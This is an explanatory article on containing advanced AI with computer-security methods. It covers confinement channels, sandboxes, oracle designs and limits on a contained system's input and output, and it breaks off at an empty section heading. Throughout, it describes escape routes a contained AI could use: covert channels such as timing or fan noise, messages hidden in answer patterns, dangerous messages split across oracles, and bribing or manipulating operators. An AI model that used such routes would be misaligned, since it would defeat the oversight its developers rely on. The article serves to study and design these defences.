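# Containing advanced AI with the methods of computer security

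## The computer-security ideas that AI containment borrowed

AI containment uses technical and procedural barriers to keep an AI system from affecting the outside world, or passing information to it, without authorization. Some authors call it "confinement" or "boxing." The barriers range from ordinary software restrictions to a computer with no network connection, and they include rules for the people who work with the system. Containment differs from alignment, which tries to give an AI system goals that its developers would endorse. A contained system may well have bad goals, but the barriers limit what it can do to pursue them.

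Most of the proposals concern machines at least as intelligent as humans, which did not exist when the proposals were written. The systems developers contain today are mainly language-model agents, in which a language model runs commands, writes code and operates other software over many steps. Parts of the proposals fit these agents only loosely. But much of the vocabulary and many of the tools came from computer security, where people have worried for more than fifty years about running programs they do not trust.

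### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to process confidential data with somebody else's program, which Lampson calls the service. Designers already knew how to stop a service from reading files it didn't need. Lampson worried that the service might take the data the customer willingly gave it and pass that data to the service's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence and can ask for restitution, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

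Lampson wanted a method that would work on any program, whatever its author had put into it. He used "confinement" to mean constraining a program while it runs, so that the customer does not have to inspect or trust it. To learn what the constraint had to cover, he collected examples of leaks and sorted their paths into three kinds.

Storage channels are places where the service can leave something for another program to read. In the simplest case the service writes the data into a file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it later. A subtler case needs no writing at all. Some systems prevent a file from being open for reading and for writing at the same time. A service with permission only to read a file can hold it open or let it go, and a second program, which keeps trying to open the same file for writing, can read each failure or success as a one or a zero. With two more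 files acting as clocks, so that each side knows when the other is ready, the two programs can exchange a stream of bits. (Lampson counts this as storage; later usage often counts it as covert.)

Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy, so the service can leak data by encoding it in the amount. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

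Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". The service might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine observes the changes in performance. This signal is slow and noisy, but Lampson points out that information theory supplies codes that will get a message through reliably as long as its effect on the machine is not exactly zero.

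If the service keeps no memory from one call to the next, the customer could prevent leaks through total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. But a program can hardly run without calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time. Lampson therefore relaxed the rule to let a confined program call other programs that are either confined too or trusted by the customer. The customer has to trust the supervisor, so it must guard every path by which data could get out.

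To confine a program, Lampson proposed listing every channel through which it could leak data and then blocking each one. The supervisor can stop a program from signaling through file locks by making a separate copy for the reader whenever somebody else tries to write to the file. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed "masking", in which the customer determines in advance what goes into the channel. For a bill, the customer states the price and the service may refuse the job. For covert channels, the supervisor has to make the program's visible load on the machine match the customer's specification, for example by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit its rate.

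The method depends on listing every channel, which Lampson acknowledged was its weak point. He thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity". His own examples covered the possibilities he had been able to think of, and he considered them sufficient only for a plausibility argument. So nobody can show that the list is complete. Proposals for AI containment have the same weakness, and the confined system might also be better than the people confining it at finding channels they missed.

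### The practical tools

Security engineers have tools for parts of Lampson's problem, and writers on AI containment have mostly adopted them unchanged. The most general is the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Lampson's cautious customer already follows this principle by giving the service access only to the items it needs as input or output.

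A sandbox is any restricted environment for running untrusted code or an AI agent. Sandboxes vary widely in strength. A software container, such as one run by Docker, is a packaged process that the operating system separates from other processes. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Processor features and a control program called the hypervisor isolate it from the host, so an intruder who takes over its operating system still has to get past the hypervisor.

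*Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of university course slides, lists virtual machines and sandboxes as forms of isolation and puts covert channels under a separate heading. The division is sensible because isolation mostly prevents communication through shared storage. Two virtual machines on the same processor still compete for processor time, and a program in one may be able to signal to the other by slowing it down.

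An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. It removes the easiest way out, but people can still carry files across it, and the machine still gives off heat and sound, which can carry data.

The remaining two ideas assume that some barrier will fail. Intrusion detection means monitoring a system for signs of an attack and alerting its operators, who must then respond. Defence in depth means using several different barriers so that one flaw does not defeat them all. The barriers have to differ in what they rely on, because two layers that depend on the same faulty kernel give about as much protection as one.

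### From untrusted programs to AI

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, made an early proposal to confine intelligent machines. Later authors repeat a short description of this proposal that closely matches one by the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that Drexler expected superhuman machines in the near future and saw them as a threat, but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

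Drexler's book also contained a plan for a sealed laboratory for molecular machines. As Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains, a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like kilometres of wall around a person, and a small spark would incinerate the device. A researcher could therefore safely build anything inside. This works because a molecular machine can escape only by getting through the wall. An AI system can affect the outside world through people who read its results and act on them, however thick the walls are.

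Vinge objected to Drexler with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to set you free. The argument assumes an enormous advantage in speed, so it does not tell us much about weaker systems, but it does identify the output that the captors asked for as the likely way out.

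The philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea more fully in *The Singularity* (2010), which discusses an intelligence explosion, where machines design more intelligent machines, which design still better ones, and so on. He distinguished internal constraints, which shape an AI system's own abilities and values, from external constraints on its relations with us. His main external constraint is an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. Developers would create the first systems at and above human level inside a simulated world whose laws allow no action that leads out of it. They would observe the systems, perhaps through several generations, and decide whether they were benign enough to access the real world.

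Chalmers then argued that his ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI system that has no effect on us is of no use to us. We must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulated world. The builders will also presumably keep some way to give the system access to the internet or to physical equipment, and many of the benefits may depend on their using it. If the system can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out. Chalmers thought a system far more intelligent than humans could get released without talking to anyone. Given some human texts, it could model our psychology and then, while we observed it, behave in whatever way would lead us to release it.

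A leakproof design must therefore also stop information from getting in. The builders would have to withhold facts about themselves, and even then the design of the simulated world might reveal some of those facts. Today's language models fail this condition before any test begins, because their training starts with a vast amount of human writing. They may not be able to use it as Chalmers feared, since he was describing a machine far more capable than any human.

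Chalmers considered confinement almost certainly impossible for such a machine. He was more hopeful about early systems at or somewhat above human level, and expected at least an initial period in which people could study them without giving them control over anything. A simulated world would slow the systems down, and simulating a whole physical environment would take a great deal of computing. He suggested an arrangement that needs less computing, in which one process simulates a simple world and separate processes run the minds of its inhabitants. This would also make it harder for the inhabitants to access and improve their own workings.

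Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put Chalmers's ideal into Lampson's terms in *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), which reached print in January 2012. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an artificially intelligent entity in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has authorized the exchange. He did not name storage channels in the definition, and Lampson had also set them aside after arguing that fairly straightforward techniques would deal with them.

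The confinement authority has no exact counterpart in Lampson's note. It gets around Chalmers's paradox, in a way, because observing the system no longer counts as a failure of confinement if the authority has approved it. But safety then depends on how well the authority judges what to approve. Yampolskiy went on to propose a protocol for restricting such exchanges. *The AI containment problem*, his later essay for general readers, illustrates covert channels with an AI system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan, but reports no experiment.

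### What changes in the transfer

Lampson's hostile program is written in advance by a person. It contains only the tricks its author thought of, and it needs an accomplice outside who knows where to look for the message. An AI system may search for a way out itself, trying one path after another and learning from each failure. It may also need no accomplice if it can persuade the people who read its output to help. In theory, Lampson's standard of confining any program covers the first difference, since blocking every channel would stop a clever program as surely as a stupid one. But in practice no one knows that every channel is blocked, so it matters a good deal how hard the program searches for one that was missed.

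The customer's position changes even more, because in AI containment the customer is the operator, who is one of the people at risk. Lampson aimed to stop a program from transmitting information to anyone except the customer who called it, and he treated what the program told that customer as outside the problem. He noted that a program might fail to perform as advertised, and saw no general technical remedy short of certifying it. Vinge and Chalmers feared misleading answers to the operator, which Lampson's rules do not restrict.

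Masking does not help much here either. It works for a bill because the customer can fix the amount beforehand, but nobody learns anything from an answer whose content was fixed beforehand. The owners of an AI system want its answers, so they have to leave open a channel whose contents they cannot fully specify. They can narrow the channel, but that makes the system somewhat less useful.

Lampson also assumed that a confined program retains nothing between calls. An agent that keeps notes or files between sessions violates this assumption. Developers often want agents to keep such records because long tasks depend on them. They could erase everything after each session, but then they could not test how the system behaves over a longer period.

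### Containment as a way to buy time

Unsurprisingly, given these difficulties, proponents do not offer containment as a permanent answer. Yampolskiy considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely to be possible and hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a lasting solution. In his earlier paper, he claims only that the protocol "might delay" harmful effects while people benefit from the system.

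The time is mainly for testing. Chalmers wanted developers to verify that a system is benign before giving it free access to the world, even if they had designed it to be benign. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) made testing central to their case in *The AGI Containment Problem*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for systems with broad abilities rather than skill at a single task. In the abstract, they start from uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do and what will motivate them, and predict that prudent research teams will test them extensively before use. But testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be dangerous. A system with the right goals would not need a container, but developers rarely get complicated software right at the first attempt, so they need somewhere to find the mistakes.

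On this view, alignment is supposed to produce a system that is safe to release, and containment gives developers a chance to find out whether it has. Chalmers did not expect the external barriers to hold indefinitely. He wrote that if a sufficiently powerful system has the wrong values at any point, we can expect disaster by the standard of our own values.

When containment is used as a testing aid, the barriers have to hold only as long as the tests last, but that is also when developers know least about the system. The tests also have to be informative, which is hard if the system can detect that it is being observed and changes its behavior. Chalmers doubted that developers would accept such constraints, because financial, intellectual or military competition might push them to skip any precaution that slows the work.

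## Limits on output: leakproofing and oracles

Yampolskiy designed his 2012 protocol to make a contained AI system's output channel very small. Other researchers have studied oracles, AI systems that can act on the world only by answering questions, and looked for incentives that would keep their answers honest.

### Safe questions

An open-ended question lets the AI system choose its own words. Yampolskiy feared that it would use them for social engineering (manipulating people into giving it access to something). His protocol therefore permits only "safe questions" with restricted answers. He calls a question safe if a human could find the answer without the system's help.

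His example is a scientist who has two potential cures for cancer that she thinks equally likely to work. Developing and testing either one would take about three years, so she asks the AI system which to try first. Suppose exactly one of them works. Without the system's answer, she would need three years if she guessed right and six if she guessed wrong, or four and a half on average. A correct answer therefore saves her a year and a half on average, and a wrong answer delays her no more than a wrong guess would have.

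Yampolskiy considered this question safe because both answers are equally likely to be correct, the scientist could find the answer herself, and it is hard to hide anything else in a one-bit answer. He compared the system to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test. He also suggested that a group of experts could review each question before anyone submits it.

To use the AI system, someone writes a question and a short list of permitted answers, and the experts check both. A program passes them to the system and returns its choice, which people then test by ordinary means. Yampolskiy wanted the system to interact only with unintelligent programs that have no option to release it. The system can't persuade such a program, but the program can have bugs, and an AI system that writes software well may be better at exploiting bugs than at persuading a guard. The program must also pass the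 answer on to a person for the answer to be useful.

Yampolskiy believed the protocol to be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI system had a full description of it. This claim is less bold than it sounds, because if the program accepts only "first" or "second", the system can send only one bit per question, however clever it is and however much it knows about the protocol. The limit depends on the number of permitted answers, so it doesn't require keeping the protocol secret. But the claim covers only the channel that the designers meant to leave open, and holds only if they have implemented the protocol correctly.

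Deciding which questions qualify is harder. The experts have to judge that a human could find the answer, that the options are about equally likely, and that none of them would do much harm if it were wrong. This is easy for a choice between two existing drugs, but much harder for most questions a research group would like to ask. Even the cancer question carries some risk. If both drugs work, the scientist will probably stop at the first success, so the system will have decided which drug people take. That matters if one of them has a harmful effect that appears only after twenty years.

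People may also loosen the rules. After a system has given good answers to a hundred two-option questions, its owners may be persuaded to allow four options, and later a sentence of explanation. The protocol does not prevent this, because it restricts only the AI system, and the owners can change the limits.

The restricted questions were one layer of a larger proposal. According to Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), the system would run in a virtual machine on a computer without internet access, and researchers could slow down the processor as a last resort. This would reduce the speed advantage on which Vinge's thought experiment about the locked house depended, but it would not make the system's answers more trustworthy.

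Yampolskiy has become more pessimistic about what such arrangements can achieve. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would require "a perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the system becomes. He now wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two possibilities. The answer to a question with k permitted answers carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit if k is 2 and two bits if k is 4. If the operators ask N such questions, the system can produce k^N sets of answers, so it can send at most N × log₂ k bits. Ten questions with four options each allow 4^10 = 1,048,576 sets of answers, or 20 bits.

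We can use the same measure to rank different ways of communicating with a contained system.

| What the system may send | Information in bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 2 |
| Ten yes/no answers | 10 | 1,024 |
| Ten answers with four options each | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| An English sentence of 100 characters | about 100 | about 10^30 |
| A technical answer of 5,000 characters | about 5,000 | more than 10^1,500 |

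The last two rows use a common rough estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, since readers can partly predict each letter from the ones before it. A system that did not have to write plausible English could fit in four or five times as much. A technical answer of 5,000 characters is only about 800 words long, but operators would have to ask 2,500 four-option questions to get the same amount of information. Live conversation would come below the table's last row, and tool use below that. Counting bits is of little use for tools because the system can act without anyone reading its output.

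In a set of slides on AI containment, Babcock calls Yampolskiy's approach "information-theoretic containment" and describes it as the strictest possible policy, because only a few bits of output leave no room for messages or tricks. He also lists it among the expensive strategies. For systems with more freedom, he offers rules of thumb about which outputs people may look at. Information is safer when the AI system controls it less directly or has optimized it for a known objective other than persuasion. Showing something to the developers is also much less risky than publishing it.

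The 20-bit figure holds only if the operators count everything they can observe. If the system may also decline to answer, each question has five possible outcomes instead of four, which raises the total to about 23 bits. If it can answer quickly or slowly, and somebody can see the difference, each question carries an extra bit, which raises the original 20 bits to 30. The operators can remove both additions with Lampson's masking, by treating silence as a fault and releasing all ten answers together at a time fixed beforehand.

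A system could also hide a message in the pattern of its answers. If the options are labeled A to D, it could choose letters that spell a word or form a sequence that an accomplice would recognize. The operators can make this harder by shuffling the options, so that chance decides which letter stands for which answer. A system that sees the shuffled list can still spell its word, but it has to accept whatever answer goes with each letter. With four options, it would be right about a quarter of the time, and anyone who checked the answers would notice. If the operators also have a program translate each letter back into its answer, without showing anyone the letters, the word disappears altogether.

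Shuffling removes any message encoded in the letters, but it does not reduce the number of bits. The system still chooses one answer out of four, and an accomplice who knows the questions can read a message from the answers themselves. A system that uses all 20 bits for a message has none left for answering correctly, but this protects the operators only where they can tell right answers from wrong ones. If two research projects are equally promising, the system can pick either without arousing suspicion.

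The total also grows over time. Answers to ten four-option questions a day add up to 7,300 bits in a year, more than the technical answer in the table. So the operators have to limit the system's output over its whole life or prevent it from continuing a message from one session to the next.

A strict limit on total bits restricts the number of possible messages but not the harm any of them can do. Twenty bits are far too few to argue with somebody, but they may be enough for ten bad recommendations, each of which sends a laboratory in the wrong direction for three years. The protocol is therefore much better at preventing persuasion than bad advice, and it relies on the experts who review the questions to guard against bad advice.

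### Oracles and their precautions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, studied question-answering systems in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their oracle acts in the world only by answering questions, but its answers need not be as short as Yampolskiy's. They expected a superintelligent system to have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. They turned to oracles, a narrower kind of system, because solving this problem in general had been harder than expected, but they concluded that even oracles present considerable challenges.

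A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering or may become dependent on the answers. But it considers them "strictly safer than general AIs", presumably because the same system, if free to act, could also answer questions, and so could do any harm an oracle could do and more.

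The comparison assumes that everything else stays the same, and it might not. People who believe oracles are safe may build a more capable one than they would otherwise have dared to, or check its advice less before following it. Either would lose some of the safety they had gained.

An oracle's operators can take physical, epistemic and motivational precautions. The physical ones include cutting its network connections, controlling who can reach the machine and keeping a reliable way to switch it off. These prevent the oracle from acting directly, but they offer no protection once someone outside reads an answer and follows it.

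Epistemic precautions limit what the oracle knows or can remember. The operators may withhold information about themselves, as Chalmers suggested for his simulated world. They may also reset the oracle after every question to a state saved before it read the question. It then cannot learn from its mistakes with a particular operator, or build up trust over many conversations and later exploit it. Resetting also meets Lampson's condition that a confined program retains nothing between calls.

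Operators still remember their earlier conversations after an oracle is reset, and if they repeat an earlier answer in their next question, the oracle learns what it said. A reset oracle will also reason in much the same way each time, so it may be able to work out what it probably said before. Still, resetting takes little effort and is sensible for an oracle that answers single questions.

Motivational precautions try to give the oracle goals that provide no reason to escape. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a powerful optimization process that does not share our values is very frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". One absurd possibility is that the system fills the universe with tiny agents whose simple questions it can answer, which would achieve the goal as written but not what its designers meant. The essay does not expect every oracle to do this, and no one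 has observed such behavior, but the example shows why designers cannot avoid the problem of specifying goals by choosing one that sounds modest.

### When the answer is the escape route

Even if the physical precautions work perfectly, with no network connection, covert channel or software flaw, an oracle can still affect the world, though only through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from this point. It notes that an oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers whose effects on the world lead to its release much later.

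They model this as a simple decision problem. A human asks a question, and the oracle chooses one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, the period over which the oracle collects reward. At least one output, called e, would eventually lead to the oracle's release and give it the highest reward available. The oracle is intelligent enough to know which output that is, so it chooses e.

The model assumes the conclusion, in a sense, since it includes a successful escape message, e, from the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst because they do not know how powerful AI systems will become or how easy people are to manipulate. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with a weaker oracle. Designers can then stop the oracle from choosing e in two ways, by making e worthless to it or by taking e off the list.

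### The counterfactual oracle

The operators could make the escape message worthless to the oracle by switching the oracle off as soon as it has produced an answer, before anyone reads the answer. The oracle would collect no reward from anything that happened afterwards, so it would have no reason to manipulate its readers, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by rewarding the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. Suppose the operators want to know a company's share price in three months. After the oracle produces a number, there is a small chance of an "erasure event", in which nobody will ever see that number. An automated system then stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source chosen beforehand and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a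 reward of zero and then read its answer. The oracle must not know which case it is in when it answers, because only an erasure gives it a reason to be accurate.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's output, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that the best strategy is to report the value one actually expects. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the price will be either 40 or 100 with equal probability, an answer of 70 has an expected penalty of 900, while an answer of 40 has an expected penalty of 1,800. In general, the expected penalty equals the variance of *F* plus the squared distance between the answer and the average of *F*. The oracle can control only that distance, so its best answer is the average, which is 70 in this example.

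Because of the factor *I*, the oracle is rewarded only when its prediction is erased before anyone reads it. It therefore reports the average outcome for cases where nobody reads the prediction. The oracle is called "counterfactual" because somebody usually does read its prediction. An escape message earns nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when there are no readers to manipulate.

A similar rule lets the operators ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. Suppose the oracle names an outcome whose true probability is *p* and states a probability *o*. If it scores 2*o* − *o*² when the outcome happens and −*o*² when it does not, its expected score is 2*po* − *o*². This is highest when *o* equals *p*, which gives an expected score of *p*². The oracle therefore maximizes its expected score by naming the most likely outcome and stating its probability honestly.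 The operators can also add up the scores of several questions within one erasure. The design does not limit the length of the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with a small experiment. They trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people could see the prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8.

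The network's error fell to zero only in the erasure cases, because the network was predicting profits in a world without its predictions. An ordinary forecaster rewarded for accuracy after publication would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast comes true partly because the forecaster made it. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy so that it has no incentive to change the outcome. The experiment demonstrates this trade-off but does not test containment, because a network that outputs one number about an imaginary company cannot escape or search for a way to do so.

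The design is demanding to use. The automated system that gives the reward must resist manipulation, because it is the only recipient of the answer that the oracle still has an incentive to deceive. The operators must specify the question precisely enough for a machine to judge the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the answer. Otherwise, the oracle has no incentive to predict the result correctly.

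They also have to accept the loss of an erased answer, which takes some discipline when the question is important. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect it. Its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the lottery would no longer create the independence it was meant to. A lower probability of erasure makes the loss rarer but slows training, because the oracle learns only from erasures.

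### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other way to stop the oracle from choosing the escape message is to make that message unavailable. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from answers that its designers believe to be safe. At the extreme, it can say only yes or no, much as in Yampolskiy's protocol. To permit more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones.

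No one has a good way to make this estimate. It depends on the reader as much as on the message, because a few bits can refer to something much longer that the reader already has. The message "Number 17" is harmless by itself but may be dangerous if the reader has a numbered list of dangerous designs. A limit on length is therefore safest when the designers also control what the answers refer to, such as a list of companies or of drugs they were already willing to test.

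The oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it. If it must choose from a list of companies the one whose stock will do best over the next week, it could earn 1 for picking the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced rewards for those in between. The designers need not even state the question if the oracle is clever enough to infer what they will reward. This lets people ask questions whose answers they can recognize as good but cannot define beforehand.

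The oracle may be able to make its own prediction come true, because people know the answer before the outcome. For example, if it names a stock, investors may buy it and raise the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on anyone knowing the answer, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is still the best after the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

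Some useful questions have no obvious correct answer, even after the advice has been followed. A funder who asks which research project is most likely to succeed, and then funds only that one, has nothing to compare it with. The paper proposes funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The funder pays for two projects to get one piece of advice, although the second project may produce something too.

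Combining answers from several oracles can defeat a limit on message length. In the paper's example, the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could run two oracles and ask each for half of the answer. This works if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and terminate it before starting the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both will benefit when people read the whole. The oracles might coordinate without communicating, since two copies of the same system can each predict what the other will do.

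Each answer to the ten four-option questions carries only two bits, but together the answers carry 20, four times the limit in the example. The operators should therefore treat them as a single message unless they can check and reward each one separately. For the same reason, the oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it maximized the reward for the next hundred, it could spread the dangerous message over all of them.

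Both designs depend on this assumption about motives, but the counterfactual oracle depends on it more. It may write as much as it likes, so if it has some goal besides its reward, such as lasting influence over the world, the lottery will not restrain it. The low-bandwidth oracle still has to choose from the list even if its goals are bad. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle maximizes reward within an episode, but do not show how to train one that does. Developers can decide when to give rewards, but this does not guarantee that the trained system will care only about those rewards. The claim that the designs would work for systems "all the way up to potential superintelligences" is thus a claim about a theoretical model, which nobody has tested on anything close to such a system.

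### What the restrictions cost

Developers now build agents that act directly, which an oracle may not do. An agent with a programming task runs the code, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again, perhaps hundreds of times. An oracle could only suggest the change. A person would have to make it, run the program and describe the result in a new question. The oracle would still be acting on the world through that person, but more slowly and at greater expense. If the operators also limit its answers to 20 bits, it can suggest the change only if somebody has already listed it among the options.

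The restriction is also easy to remove. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a program that carries out the commands it writes, so a company that owned a capable oracle could turn it into a capable agent with fairly little extra work.

A defender of oracles can reply that they do not have to replace agents. A few scientific questions may be so valuable that answering them would justify the arrangement. The cancer example looks stronger with more candidates. Suppose exactly one of 32 possible cures works, and a laboratory can test only one at a time, with each test taking three years. Without help, it will need 16.5 tests on average, or 49.5 years. With a correct answer from an oracle, it will need only one test, or three years. The answer takes 5 bits, just within the limit in the example of the two oracles. A real laboratory would test several candidates at once, so the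 oracle would mostly save it money. But a few bits can still be very valuable when testing is slow and people were willing to test every candidate anyway.

So the reply works for choosing among candidates, but somebody has to come up with the candidates. Much of the difficulty in science is in coming up with them, and that requires longer answers. Specifying a protein made of 200 amino acids, each one of 20 standard types, takes about 864 bits, more than forty times the capacity of the ten questions. The operators cannot safely get the protein in small pieces either, because they can't tell whether the first ten amino acids are right until they have all 200 and can test the result. This is the case in which separate answers can combine into something dangerous.

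A counterfactual oracle could send the whole design at once. But in an erasure, when no human sees the answer, an automated laboratory would have to make and test a protein designed by a system its owners did not trust. The answer would then act on the world through the laboratory's equipment, which the designers of an oracle did not intend. The owners could instead ask for forecasts of experiments that people had already planned. This would be much safer, but people would again have to think of the experiments.

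Some questions do not require a dangerous system. If a specialized program can rank 32 drugs, a laboratory has no reason to build a general intelligence and then confine it to five bits of output. The case for an oracle is strongest for questions that have few possible answers but require broad knowledge, such as which of several research projects to fund. A funder could compare the oracle's choices with random ones for some years at modest risk. It would have to avoid asking the oracle to explain its choices, though, since even a one-sentence explanation would carry about twenty times as much information as the choice itself.

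## Limits on input and the protection of human operators

Withholding information, one of the epistemic precautions for oracles, matters for any contained system, because a system that knows its operators and its sandbox well can do more with the same few words of output. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat this as a separate and unusual security problem. It is unusual because almost any information might help an AI system that is trying to escape, whereas in ordinary computer security people mostly know which information is sensitive.

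### What the system should not know

The most obvious examples of sensitive information are personal facts about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation, salesmanship or computer security, and manuals for the software and hardware on which the system runs. The system could use a manual to work out where to look for a flaw in its sandbox, and researchers' personal details to decide whom to approach and how. A somewhat more capable system could learn psychology from novels, or something about its own circuits from physics. A system that can run experiments might not need any texts, since humans learned how their own environment works without them. The list of sensitive information therefore has no clear end, much like Lampson's list of channels.

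Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", which keeps a product safe only until attackers learn how it works, as they usually do. Babcock and colleagues think containment is different because researchers control all the information the contained system learns from. On that premise, they describe three grades of restriction, which they call light, medium and heavy according to the burden on developers.

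Under light containment, researchers avoid giving the system sensitive material. A large dataset may still contain some by accident, so the guidelines suggest a content filter, although the researcher makes the final decision.

Under medium containment, the system interacts only with a virtual environment that contains as few clues as possible about the outside, so that it can't deduce that it is software running in a larger world. Babcock and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's program for playing Atari games arguably already worked this way. Resetting the system between runs, as with oracles, would also count as medium containment.

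Heavy containment would put all of the system's computations inside the virtual world, along with everything it sees and does. The developers would also need a proof that even a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. A game-playing program sees only the game, but it runs on a real computer and might learn about that computer, for example by timing its own calculations. If the system's mind is part of the simulated world, studying its own workings teaches it only about the simulation. Chalmers's less demanding arrangement lacks this advantage because it runs the minds in separate processes.

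Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain such a proof. Nobody knows how much information is too much. They cite a speculation that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data. They also cite Dileep George, cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued instead that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. A sealed world would also make the system less useful, because a system that knows nothing about human bodies can't recommend which cancer drug to test first.

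### Do developers control what the system learns?

The premise fits the Atari program well, but not language models. Their training on the public web is the obstacle, as it was for Chalmers's leakproof world. The web contains software manuals, psychology textbooks, sales advice, the names and publications of AI researchers, and plenty of writing about sandboxes and containment. A broad enough training sample probably includes some of the proposals for containing the model. Developers choose the training data, but there is far too much of it for anyone to read, so they don't know exactly what it contains. Agents also get new information as they work, by opening files, reading documentation or searching the web.

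Developers could still filter the training data, as the guidelines suggest for light containment. The nearest modern test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), used a multi-stage filter to remove text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the pretraining data (the large body of text from which a model first learns). Filtering did not reduce the models' general capabilities, but the models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

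The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to undo a safeguard. This is a serious threat to open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of two thousand long books. Filtering also performed comparably to the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

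So developers can apparently keep a model ignorant of a chosen subject without making it worse at everything else. The same approach may not work for knowledge of the model's own containment, which *Deep Ignorance* did not test. A coding agent can do without specialized biology, but it needs to understand operating systems, network rules and file permissions, which are also the parts of a sandbox. If it knew too little about them to understand its sandbox, it could hardly write software.

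Psychology would be even harder to remove from the training data. A filter might catch manuals on salesmanship, but not every novel in which one character persuades another. Filtering also affects only what a model learns in training, so an agent that can search the web can still read the material that was removed.

A narrower filter may be more practical. Developers could remove papers on AI containment and the names of their own staff, and keep descriptions of their own barriers off the web. The system would then have to discover those facts by probing, which monitors have some chance of noticing. This proposal is conjecture, but the filter would have much less to remove than one that excludes all knowledge of computers or people.

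### The conflict with learning human values

Babcock and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own proposal. They want developers to use containers to work on value learning, in which an AI system learns what humans value and then promotes it. Such a system needs information about people's preferences, which it could also use to manipulate them. For example, if one of its operators gives up her evenings to care for a sick parent, the system would need to know this to help her, but it could also offer to help her parent in exchange for its release.

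Babcock and colleagues hope that some subset of this information is enough to develop value learning but not enough for social engineering, though they don't identify one. Developers might, for instance, use the recorded choices of anonymous strangers and withhold everything about the staff. That would keep the AI from exploiting an operator's worry about a sick parent, but not from using appeals that work on most people. Babcock and colleagues expect value learning to make information hiding less effective against social engineering, and conclude that developers will need other measures to manage the risk.

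### The AI-box games

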